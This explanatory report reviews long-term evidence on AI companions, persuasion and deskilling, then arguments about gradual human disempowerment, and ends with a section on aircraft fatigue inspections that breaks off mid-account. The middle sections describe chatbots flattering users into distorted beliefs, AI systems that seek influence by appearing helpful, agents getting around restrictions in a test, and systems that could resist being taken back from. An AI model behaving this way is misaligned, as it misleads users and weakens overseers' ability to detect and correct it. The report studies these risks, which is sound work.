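In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a chatbot behaved like a friend. They used a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The friendlier versions joked, expressed simulated emotions and showed an interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and had them talk to it about either personal matters or politics for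 five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points. A developer who relied on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people continue to enjoy a friendly manner.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. People's sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the friendlier versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. The friendlier versions also left people 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation, and this effect did not appear a month later.

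About 23% of participants liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder at parting from it. Kirk and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of dependency forming, though it falls far short of a diagnosis of addiction. Some people would fit the pattern by chance because ratings fluctuate, so the difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendlier version of the chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more person showed the pattern.

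The trial found no benefit or harm to wellbeing from the friendlier versions. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which makes a large effect within a month unlikely. There is no evidence of a smaller harm, but the result doesn't exclude one of 0.02 standard deviations a month, which would reach 0.24 in a year if it kept growing at that rate.

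People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggested that the political conversations had helped, not that the personal ones had done harm. However, Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so other differences between the groups could explain the apparent benefit.

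### A year with a companion chatbot

Wellbeing studies become less conclusive as they get longer. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower wellbeing, and linked this to less contact with other people. In the second survey, 108 respondents had stopped using chatbots. The study counted their use as zero, and leaving them out gave similar results.

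Following the same people for a year gives better evidence than asking them once, but the users still chose how much time to spend with the chatbot. If someone's closest friends moved away that year, she might have talked to the chatbot more and felt worse because they left, and the chatbot might even have made her feel better than she would have without it.

Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The results would look too bleak if people the chatbot had helped were busy with new friends and skipped the survey, or too good if those who had become most isolated didn't reply. The study applied a *Heckman correction*, which estimates who is likely to return and adjusts the results. The correction is reliable only if its assumptions about why people drop out are accurate.

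*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also followed users of AI companions. Psychological impact was most closely associated with how much users felt the companion acted on its own, how strongly they experienced the relationship, and how heavily they engaged with it. These associations may help identify people at risk, but the same self-selection problem applies.

### How long persuasion lasts

Beliefs are easier to study than wellbeing, because researchers can measure an opinion before and after a conversation and know which view the chatbot argued for. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still present two months later. This change was an improvement,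 so a lasting effect on belief isn't necessarily a harm.

Political opinions returned towards their starting point faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to persuade people of a position on a political issue. A month after one of their experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

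Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In September 2026 they again questioned 2,782 people who had discussed a policy with an AI system or a human persuader five to ten months earlier. Both kinds of conversation had typically lasted about 15 minutes.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
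|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

In a separate experiment, AI raised far more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect of either the AI or the fundraisers on a new decision to donate. They had registered a plan in advance for the original experiments but not for this follow-up.

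About a seventh of the AI systems' effect on opinions therefore remained after a median of ten months. If 40% of the effect remained after the first month and it kept fading at the same rate, only about one ten-thousandth would be left after ten months. Together, the two results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then slowly, although the experiments used different models, people and issues.

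Repeated conversations could gradually change a person's opinion even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose each weekly conversation moves an opinion by 1 point, and 90% of the accumulated shift lasts until the next. The total shift will approach 10 points and stay near that level as long as the conversations continue. Whether real conversations add up this way is an open question, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

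These experiments are also a poor guide to the effects of flattery. A chatbot instructed to argue for a policy pushes everyone in the same direction, so the average opinion moves. A chatbot that agrees too readily may make both supporters and opponents of a policy more certain that they are right, so the average could stay the same while both groups become more extreme. To detect this, researchers would have to measure how far each person's opinion had moved.

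### Distorted beliefs and borrowed decisions in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025, rather than conversations that researchers had asked trial participants to have. AI models rated the conversations' potential to "disempower" users, meaning to distort their beliefs, replace their own value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The researchers were studying individual users, not a loss of control by society as a whole.

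About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. The most common cause was the chatbot flattering users by agreeing with what they already thought, for example that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. The chatbot rarely made things up. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm.

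Signs that harm had occurred were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it.

Developers who rely on users' ratings to find these harms may miss distorted beliefs. In a separate collection of rated conversations, those with signs of regrettable actions received fewer thumbs-up than average, but those with signs of distorted beliefs received more, presumably because the users didn't know that anything had gone wrong.

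Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. This was partly because people talked more about personal subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Sharma and colleagues can't say whether Claude's behaviour changed, whether users confided in it more, or whether different people began to leave ratings. For example, if better models make fewer simple mistakes, users will send fewer complaints about those mistakes, and troubling personal conversations will make up a larger share of the rated ones.

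The analysis treats every conversation separately, so it can't show that anyone changed over time. If a user regretted the chatbot's advice six months later and never mentioned it, the harm would not appear in the figures. The AI models' ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

### Doctors' skills after working with AI

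Sharma and colleagues don't treat every lost skill as a harm. For example, a sailor who relies on satellite navigation may never need to steer by the stars. But losing a skill can be dangerous if the tool that replaces it sometimes fails, or if people need the skill to check the tool's work.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI to mark suspicious areas on the screen. When doctors find adenomas more often, fewer of their patients later develop cancer. If a doctor's unaided skill declined, the resulting cancers might take years to appear, but a fall in her detection rate could reveal the problem much sooner.

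According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues compared this rate in colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after.

| Period | Colonoscopies without AI | With at least one adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
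| Three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall also persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the study was observational, and the "after" period began when all the doctors were first exposed to AI. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the rate varied with the season, detection would have fallen without any loss of skill. A comparison with similar doctors who never received AI would have helped. The review found no other study with direct evidence of deskilling.

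AI may also help people learn a skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had trained with AI to doctors who had trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained group had better results in their later work. This evidence is even weaker, because the study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Both findings could be true, because beginners might learn what an adenoma looks like from the marks on the screen, while experts might start to search less carefully.

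It is also uncertain whether AI improves detection in everyday practice. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that randomised trials were promising but more recent studies of routine use have cast doubt on the benefit. A hospital could check its own doctors by switching the AI off for a random selection of procedures each month. Some patients might miss a benefit, so the hospital would have to decide how many of these procedures it could justify.

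### How long researchers have followed people

| Possible effect | Longest follow-up | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation changes a political opinion | 5 to 10 months | Shown, but most of the effect fades |
| One conversation weakens a conspiracy belief | 2 months | Shown |
| A friendlier chatbot increases attachment | 4 weeks | Shown |
| A friendlier chatbot affects wellbeing | 4 weeks | No effect found |
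| Using a companion chatbot lowers wellbeing | About 1 year | Suggested by an observational study |
| Working with AI weakens a doctor's unaided skill | 3 months | Suggested by an observational study |

None of these studies randomly assigned people to a year of chatbot use. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would require about 1,600 people in each of two groups to remain at the end of the year. If only 37% returned, as in the Character.AI study, researchers would have to recruit about 8,600 people in total, more than four times as many as Kirk and colleagues had in their month-long trial. Adjusting for participants' starting scores would reduce that number but would not remove the bias from people dropping out.

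It would also be hard to find a comparison group that stays away from chatbots for a year. A third of the British adults in Kirk and colleagues' sample had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. A more practical trial would let everyone keep using a chatbot and randomly vary how readily it agrees with them or how warmly it behaves. A developer could then learn which version is better for people after a year, but not whether they would have been better off without a chatbot.

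## Influence that AI systems gain gradually

Several writers argue that AI systems could come to hold great influence as a society hands over much of its work and many of its decisions to them, without any single event alarming enough to make people stop. The society may then find it harder to go back than one person would. A man who lets a chatbot write to his sister, for example, can still decide to write to her himself.

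Suppose a city's benefits office uses an AI system to draft letters. A year later the system sorts applications, then decides the simple ones, and eventually decides nearly all of them. Waiting times fall at each step. The system also takes over compiling the monthly figures on errors and appeals. After six years, the officials who could decide claims have left. If the system now refuses people who are entitled to help, the office has no independent figures from which to detect the errors and no staff who can take over the decisions.

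The argument has three premises:

1. Influence passes to AI systems in steps that each look beneficial.
2. The signals that would show a problem, such as profits, ratings and official statistics, stay good or come to depend on the systems.
3. Going back becomes more expensive with time.

The second premise implies a longer detection delay, and the third implies a longer repair delay. The argument needs both premises, because people could stop in time if they had reliable signals, and could still correct a mistake they noticed late if they could easily go back.

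In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expected AI to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Human intentions would have less and less influence on events, and there might never be a point when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. His 2021 remark about "a thousand tiny pieces" describes the same kind of decline.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people tolerably well so far because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. In the United States, payments for labour have made up about 60% of the economy for over a century. If AI systems do the work instead, institutions lose less by ignoring people's wishes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue,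 which depend less on taxes and can act more independently of their citizens.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes an *accumulative* hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario for 2040, propaganda, surveillance, insecure household devices and mass unemployment have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. She answers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected. She cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency, but this example only partly supports her argument, since the world recovered.

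### Why people hand over influence

Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of AI's growing influence to competition. A firm that checks every AI decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, and may lose customers to it. Employers also pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for software. Expectations add to the pressure to adopt AI. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers more reason to use AI.

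Programming offers some of the clearest evidence. Developers already let AI tools write a noticeable share of public code, and the early burst of output at projects that adopted Cursor shows the appeal. The first premise would predict this delegation, but developers who still choose what to build and can reject the code have given up little influence.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that wages may disappear, but that people as a whole would probably keep their economic power. They own the shares and the AI companies, so they would receive the income, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Power would likely end up concentrated in a few people. The essay also argues that handing decisions to *aligned* AI systems, which try to do what people want, could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.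 Its guess is that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

However, owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. In an interview with Filan, Christiano described a rich person who gives orders to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out whom to hold responsible. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of English landed aristocrats, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so their example fits the critic's prediction at least as well. Somebody who owns no shares would lose influence in either outcome.

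### Good figures during a decline

A police force can reduce complaints by preventing crime or by making it harder to complain. An AI system that tries many strategies and keeps whichever lowers the number of complaints may settle on the second. People can improve the measure when they notice the problem, but Christiano expects that improving it will become too complex for them and that they will hand that task to AI systems too.

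Even accurate statistics can hide a shift of influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay wealthy or grow richer while AI systems direct a rising share of the economy. In the following invented example, spending that people direct grows by 3% a year, while spending that AI systems direct grows by 30%.

| Year | Directed by people | Directed by AI systems | AI systems' share |
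|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 133 | 14 | 9% |
| 20 | 179 | 190 | 52% |
| 30 | 240 | 2,620 | 92% |

People have more to spend every year and economic growth keeps accelerating, so a government that watched only growth and household spending would see nothing wrong. Whether something is wrong depends on what the AI systems buy and for whom.

In smaller cases from 2025 and 2026, the signals people used to judge AI systems looked good despite a fault. Users gave good ratings to the flattering GPT-4o update and to the belief-distorting conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. People already use AI systems to check other AI systems, as METR's investigators did after the Hugging Face attack. But people noticed the flattery and the attack within days, so the signals were not yet misleading enough to hide either problem.

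*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders might find it fairly easy to agree on a change of course. But people have to want such advisers, and the essay also imagines a world in which they don't. In that world, companies sell AI systems that flatter customers and play down future risks, and customers treat warnings as attacks on their status. Even a truthful adviser would give no warning if it shared everyone's mistaken expectations.

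### The cost of going back

Christiano gave Filan two reasons why people may be unable to take work back from AI systems. First, nobody else may be able to do it as efficiently. Second, if misaligned systems do nearly all the work, including that of armies, they could stop people from taking it back. The first reason applies even if every system behaves well. It is an example of a dilemma that David Collingridge saw in technology generally, which is that people learn what a technology does only when it has become hard to change.

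Attempts to compensate people for lost economic influence can weaken their political influence. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays an income to people who have lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government then depends less on its citizens' taxes, while the citizens depend on its payments.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that AI systems that don't care about people would still have reason to leave them enough resources, as long as what the systems would lose without human help, plus what they would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share that humans need. Suppose the systems would lose 15% of all resources without human help and another 10% in a conflict, and humans need 20%. The systems do better by leaving humans their share. Once the loss from going without human help falls to 5%, the systems do better by taking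 that share. People would then need laws that bind the systems whether or not obeying is in the systems' interest.

Evidence from attempts to go back is limited and mixed. OpenAI could quickly restore the previous GPT-4o because it had kept that version, whereas the Polish doctors may have lost some of their unaided skill within three months. These cases suggest that how hard it is to go back depends heavily on whether anyone has kept the alternative usable.

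Waiting to respond to a gradual decline is sensible if the decline is slow compared with the response. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that much of the work can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it has begun and can use powerful AI to help solve it. But Christiano told Filan that AI might take only one to five years to go from doubling human productivity to making human labour obsolete. In the invented economy above, a government that starts work on a policy when the AI systems' share reaches 9%, and takes ten years to agree on it, acts when the share is 52%.

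Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist much earlier. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and unions in the creative industries have gone on strike over AI. He criticises Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for describing feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows it. He expects countries to diverge, with the European Union's labour protection softening the shock there.

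Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they fear that AI could help governments suppress protest and that countries that hold back would fall behind. Jedlička is right that they say little about open conflict. His own examples are not very reassuring, since he acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. People are also likely to resist losing a job, which they notice at once, more readily than losing influence slowly.

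### Influence that AI systems seek

Officials in the benefits office handed over each task because it saved time, not because the system tried to gain power. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on such handovers. The second half of *What failure looks like* concerns systems that do try to increase their influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wanted influence would also perform well, because being useful would help it gain influence. Developers therefore can't exclude such systems by choosing those that seem helpful.

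Christiano didn't know how often training would produce AI systems that seek influence. He expected such systems to behave well until a crisis, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, in which many automated systems failed together and people could not recover. If developers had promptly fixed every small failure before then, there might have been no medium-sized failure to serve as a warning.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes a related distinction by Bales. In *domination*, AI systems exercise power over people. In *incapacitation*, they undermine people's power to get what they want, and in *disenfranchisement*, they play the key role in determining humanity's future. Unlike domination, disenfranchisement could come about through convenience alone.

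An inspector who suspects that a system seeks influence can test whether it deceives people or gets around restrictions. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions in 2026, though apparently to do well in a test rather than to gain lasting power. If officials have just stopped checking a system's decisions, such tests may show nothing wrong with it. The inspector then has to visit the office, ask who reviews the decisions, and find out when a reviewer last overturned one.

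### Measuring delegation before it does harm

Delegation does little lasting harm if people can notice a bad result and take the work back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* holds that humanity is permanently disempowered only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence or a temporary handover isn't enough. Early measurements should therefore cover both how much people have handed over and how easily they could take it back.

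The indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose mostly concern the first of these.

| Area | Proposed indicators | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; unsupervised AI spending | A high share may include work that people can easily take back |
| Culture | Share of popular content made mainly by AI; number and depth of relationships between people and AI | People may still choose and edit what AI produces |
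| Government | Complexity of laws; role of AI in courts, policy and security; whether democratic methods still change outcomes | Laws can also grow more complex without AI |

Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell whether AI is giving people useful help or they are losing influence to it, and at what point the loss becomes critical. For military AI, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests methods similar to long-term studies or trend forecasting, which might reveal a decline before its worst effects occur. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their data, much as regulators track risks to the whole financial system.

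A more exact measure exists for one person who takes advice from an AI system. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines it as

disempowerment = what she could first have achieved alone − what she can now expect to achieve,

with both values judged by her original goals. If she could have achieved 60 alone and can expect 75 with the adviser, the result is −15, which is a gain. If bad advice and a declining ability to manage by herself reduce her prospects to 50, the result is 10. The paper doesn't cover an adviser that changes the goals themselves. In practice, the first value is also hard to obtain, because few people or offices measured what they could do before they started using AI.

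An institution can learn more by regularly doing some of the work without AI. Sharma and colleagues rate users' reliance on AI partly by how well they function when it is unavailable, and an office could assess itself the same way. If the benefits office receives 5,000 claims a month and gives 100 random ones to officials who decide without the system, it will have 1,200 such decisions after a year. If officials refuse about a fifth of claims, this is enough to detect a gap of three or four percentage points between their refusal rate and the system's.

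The officials stay in practice, and the office learns how many more officials it would need to take back the rest of the work. However, 100 applicants a month may wait longer. The office couldn't tell from a difference in refusal rates whether the officials or the system had judged better, so it would also need an independent reviewer to examine a sample of decisions from each.

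## Aircraft fatigue: planning inspections for cracks nobody has seen

The benefits office can't calculate how often to check its AI system's decisions, because nobody has found a law for how quickly such faults grow. Aircraft engineers have such a law for fatigue cracks, and they use it to schedule inspections for cracks that nobody has seen.

When an airliner climbs, cabin pressure stretches its metal skin slightly, and the skin relaxes as the plane descends. No single flight comes close to breaking the metal, but thousands of flights can start a crack at a rivet hole or a scratch and lengthen it. Engineers call this damage *fatigue*. A crack may grow for decades before it reaches its *critical length*, at which an ordinary flight can break the part.

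### Retiring parts before they crack

Engineers first tried to keep cracks from forming. Under the *safe-life* rule, they estimate how many flights a part can withstand, and airlines retire it well before then. The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952 as the first jet airliner, had a planned life of 10,000 flights. A test cabin later survived 16,000 simulated flights before it failed at a window corner, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. But in January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after only 1,290 flights.

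Airlines stopped flying the Comet while de Havilland modified it to guard against every cause its engineers could imagine, which did not include fatigue in the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March, and on 8 April another Comet, which had made 900 flights, broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

Investigators then put a Comet that had already made 1,230 flights into a water tank and simulated more flights by pumping water in and out of its cabin. The cabin burst at the corner of a window after 1,830 simulated flights. The earlier test had been misleading because de Havilland had used the same cabin to prove the design's strength, at up to twice the normal pressure. This had permanently changed the metal at the window corners, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets in service, which had never been put under such pressure. From 1956, British rules required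 a fatigue test on a cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

A safe life also depends on new parts being sound. In December 1969, a wing broke off an American F-111 military aircraft that had flown for only 105 hours. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010) attributes the failure to a flaw that formed when a part was forged and that fatigue then extended. Tests on sound parts could not have predicted the failure.

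The US Air Force responded by loading the wings of its F-111s on the ground at −40 °C, which makes the steel more brittle. A wing with a dangerous flaw would break in the test, so any flaws in a wing that survived had to be small. From 1974, the Air Force required designers to assume that new structures already contained flaws.

### A second part to carry the load

After the Comet crashes, airliner manufacturers increasingly relied on *fail-safe* design, in which other parts can carry the load if one breaks. In the Boeing 707-300, the main beam of the tailplane (the small wing at the tail) had three metal strips, called chords, running along it. The middle chord carried almost no load unless the top one failed.

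On 14 May 1977, a Dan-Air 707 carrying cargo was about to land at Lusaka, Zambia, when the right side of its tailplane came off. All six people on board died. In the official British report, *Aircraft Accident Report No. 9/78*, Wilkinson (1979) found that over about 7,200 flights, a crack had grown from a fastener hole in the top chord of a tailplane beam. After the chord broke, the rest of the beam had probably held for up to 100 more flights.

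Somebody therefore had to notice the broken chord within about 100 flights. According to the Accidents Investigation Branch's *AIB Accident Findings*, the scheduled inspections could not detect a partial crack but would probably have revealed a completely broken chord. The last routine check of the tailplane's exterior was 176 flights before the crash, so the chord was probably still in one piece then. A more thorough inspection covered only a quarter of the fleet every 14,000 flying hours, or about 4,900 flights at this aircraft's average flight length.

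Wilkinson pointed out that a structure with one back-up is fail-safe only while the main part is intact. Once that part breaks, the airline has to find the break before the back-up weakens too.

Boeing had tested the back-up on earlier 707s, which had a smaller tailplane and only two chords, but relied on calculations for the new design. When test flights showed that the new tailplane twisted too easily, Boeing replaced part of the upper skin with steel to stiffen it. This put more load on the fasteners, and nobody fatigue-tested the modified tailplane.

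After the crash, airlines inspected the other aircraft of this type and found cracks in 38 of 521, according to the FAA's *Boeing 707-300*. The FAA ordered the first inspections within four days, and later required airlines to repeat them every 375 flights. In December 1978 it adopted a rule called *damage tolerance* for future airliner designs. Manufacturers had to assess how damage would grow and use the results to set inspections that would find it before it became catastrophic.

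### How long a crack takes to grow

The calculation usually starts from the Paris law, named after the engineer Paul Paris, who helped develop it in the early 1960s:

d*a*/d*N* = *C*(Δ*K*)^*m*, where Δ*K* = *Y* · Δσ · √(π*a*).

Here *a* is the length of the crack, *N* is the number of flights, and d*a*/d*N* is the growth per flight. The *stress range* Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress during a flight. Δ*K* measures how severely each flight strains the metal at the crack's tip, and is calculated from the stress range and the crack's length. *Y* depends on the shape of the part and the crack. Engineers find *C* and *m* by growing cracks in samples of the metal.

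Consider an invented part with *C* = 10⁻¹⁰ (for growth in metres per flight and Δ*K* in MPa√m), *m* = 3, *Y* = 1 and a stress range of 100 megapascals (MPa). Inspectors can find a crack once it is 2 mm long, and the part may break when the crack reaches 50 mm. At 2 mm, Δ*K* is 100 × √(π × 0.002), or about 7.9, so the crack grows by about 0.00005 mm per flight. Adding up the growth from 2 mm to 50 mm gives

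*N* = 2 / (*C*(*Y*Δσ√π)³) × (1/√0.002 − 1/√0.05) ≈ 64,000 flights.

| Length of crack | Flights since it was 2 mm long | Growth in the next 1,000 flights at the current rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 0 | 0.05 mm |
| 5 mm | 29,500 | 0.2 mm |
| 10 mm | 44,400 | 0.6 mm |
| 20 mm | 54,900 | 1.6 mm |
| 50 mm | 64,300 | 6.2 mm |

Almost half of the time passes before the crack is 5 mm long. Finding smaller cracks is therefore much more useful than building parts that survive longer ones. If inspectors could find only cracks of at least 10 mm, they would have about 20,000 flights to find one instead of 64,000. But if the part could survive a 100 mm crack instead of a 50 mm one, they would gain fewer than 5,000 flights.

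The result is also very sensitive to stress. Crack growth depends on the cube of the stress range, so a range 20% higher than expected cuts the 64,000 flights to about 37,000. Boeing underestimated the stress on the 707's tailplane. When it measured the loads in flight after the accident, it found that the tailplane shook about five times a second during landing with the speedbrakes up. The original fatigue analysis had left out these loads, which is why the crack grew faster than expected.

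Real cracks don't follow the simple formula exactly, either. Once the crack in the Dan-Air tailplane was about 7 mm long, it grew at a fairly steady rate of 1 mm every 125 flights instead of accelerating, and then it jumped 21 mm in a single flight. Engineers can refine the calculation by letting *Y* change as the crack grows and by including the mix of loads in each flight, but they still need a margin for error.

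### When three inspections are not three chances

One way to provide a margin is to inspect the part about every 21,000 flights, a third of the 64,000 flights. Even if the crack reaches 2 mm just after an inspection, the airline has three chances to find it, when it is about 4 mm, 9 mm and 43 mm long. The chance that one inspection finds a crack is its *probability of detection*. If this is 90% and the inspections are independent, the probability that all three miss the crack is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000.

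Researchers estimate the probability of detection by giving inspectors samples with known cracks and recording the share they find at each length. A figure of 90% is probably too low for a 43 mm crack in plain view, but it may be too high for a small one that a tired mechanic has to find at night on a dirty aircraft.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Suppose 1% of cracks lie where the inspection method can't detect them, and inspectors find each of the others 90% of the time. Three inspections then miss

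0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

or 11 cracks in 1,000 instead of one. Ten inspections would still miss 10 in 1,000. The average probability of detection is now 89.1% instead of 90%, a difference too small for most tests to reveal. The inspections can also fail together if the same badly trained person does all of them, or if each inspector assumes that the last one would have found anything serious.

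### Many small cracks at once

On 28 April 1988, a section of cabin roof about 5.5 metres long tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet over Hawaii. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed with the other 94 people on board. In *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage.

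The roof had failed along a joint where two sheets of skin overlapped. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* explains that glue was meant to carry the load across the joint, but in some places it had not bonded properly. Where the bond failed, the rivets carried the load instead, and small cracks formed at many neighbouring rivet holes.

Such cracks make the inspection calculation unreliable because it follows a single crack. In the invented part, a crack takes about 20,000 flights to grow from 10 mm to 50 mm. But if five 10 mm cracks lie end to end with very little metal between them, they can join into a 50 mm crack within a few flights. An inspector who judged each crack by its own length would greatly overestimate the time left to find them.

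The 737's back-up failed for the same reason. *Demonstrating damage tolerance of composite airframes* notes that the design should have limited any damage to about 40 inches (1 metre), but the design didn't allow for many simultaneous cracks. Engineers had expected reinforcing straps to stop a tear, after which a flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. Because they thought such damage would be obvious, they had left the thin fuselage skin out of an extra inspection programme for older 737s.

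Aloha also scheduled inspections by flying hours, although the number of flights matters more for fatigue in a pressurised cabin. The airline planned its heaviest check every 15,000 hours, a shorter interval than the 20,000 Boeing recommended. But this aircraft's flights averaged only 24 minutes, and Aloha's fleet made about twice as many flights per hour as Boeing had assumed, so Aloha's interval was about 50% longer than Boeing's when measured in flights.

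There had been other chances to find the damage. A passenger noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but didn't tell the crew. In 1987 the FAA had ordered airlines to inspect one pair of joints, although Boeing had recommended inspecting several more, including the one that failed. Aloha had inspected and repaired a joint under this order, but investigators found cracks in it that the required test should have detected. The airline's records were too poor to show whether its staff had done the test badly or not at all.

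More frequent inspections don't help if the cracks are too small to find until shortly before they join. The FAA therefore added a limit on service life, in a rule that took effect on 14 January 2011, almost 23 years after the accident. A manufacturer must set a *limit of validity*, the number of flights or flying hours for which tests and analysis show that widespread cracking will not occur. Airlines can't fly the aircraft beyond that limit unless the FAA approves an extension. The limit brings back part of the safe-life rule and applies it to the whole aircraft.

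According to Werfelman (2011), the rule gave manufacturers 18 months to five years to develop their programmes, and airlines another two and a half to six years to carry out the inspections.

### Corrosion follows the calendar

Fatigue cracks don't grow in an aircraft parked beside the sea, but its metal can still corrode. The rate depends on humidity, salt, spilled liquids and the condition of the paint and sealant. These vary so much between aircraft, and between parts of the same aircraft, that engineers have no general formula like the Paris law for predicting when corrosion will become dangerous.

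Corrosion and fatigue can also make each other worse. In the early 737s, moisture got into the joints where the glue had failed and loosened more of the glue, which shifted more of the load to the rivets. Airlines reported this corrosion in 1970. Boeing introduced a new joint for aircraft it built from 1972 and told airlines how to inspect the older ones, but those aircraft, including the Aloha one, kept the old design.

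After the accident, investigators found bulging skin, missing rivets and flaking paint along the joints of almost every 737 that Aloha owned. The NTSB concluded that pilots and mechanics had come to accept these signs of corrosion as normal. People have time to get used to damage that develops slowly, so they may not report symptoms that everyone can see.

The FAA responded by making corrosion programmes mandatory. Airlines have to inspect particular areas at fixed intervals of months or years, however little the aircraft has flown. If they find more corrosion than the programme allows, they have to treat it and improve their prevention, for example by inspecting more often. They have no formula for the next interval, so they base it on what the inspections find.

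### China Airlines 611

On 7 February 1980, a six-month-old China Airlines Boeing 747 landed in Hong Kong with its nose too high and scraped its tail along the runway. A crew flew it back to Taiwan without pressurising the cabin, and the next day mechanics fitted a temporary patch. In late May they replaced the patch with a permanent one.

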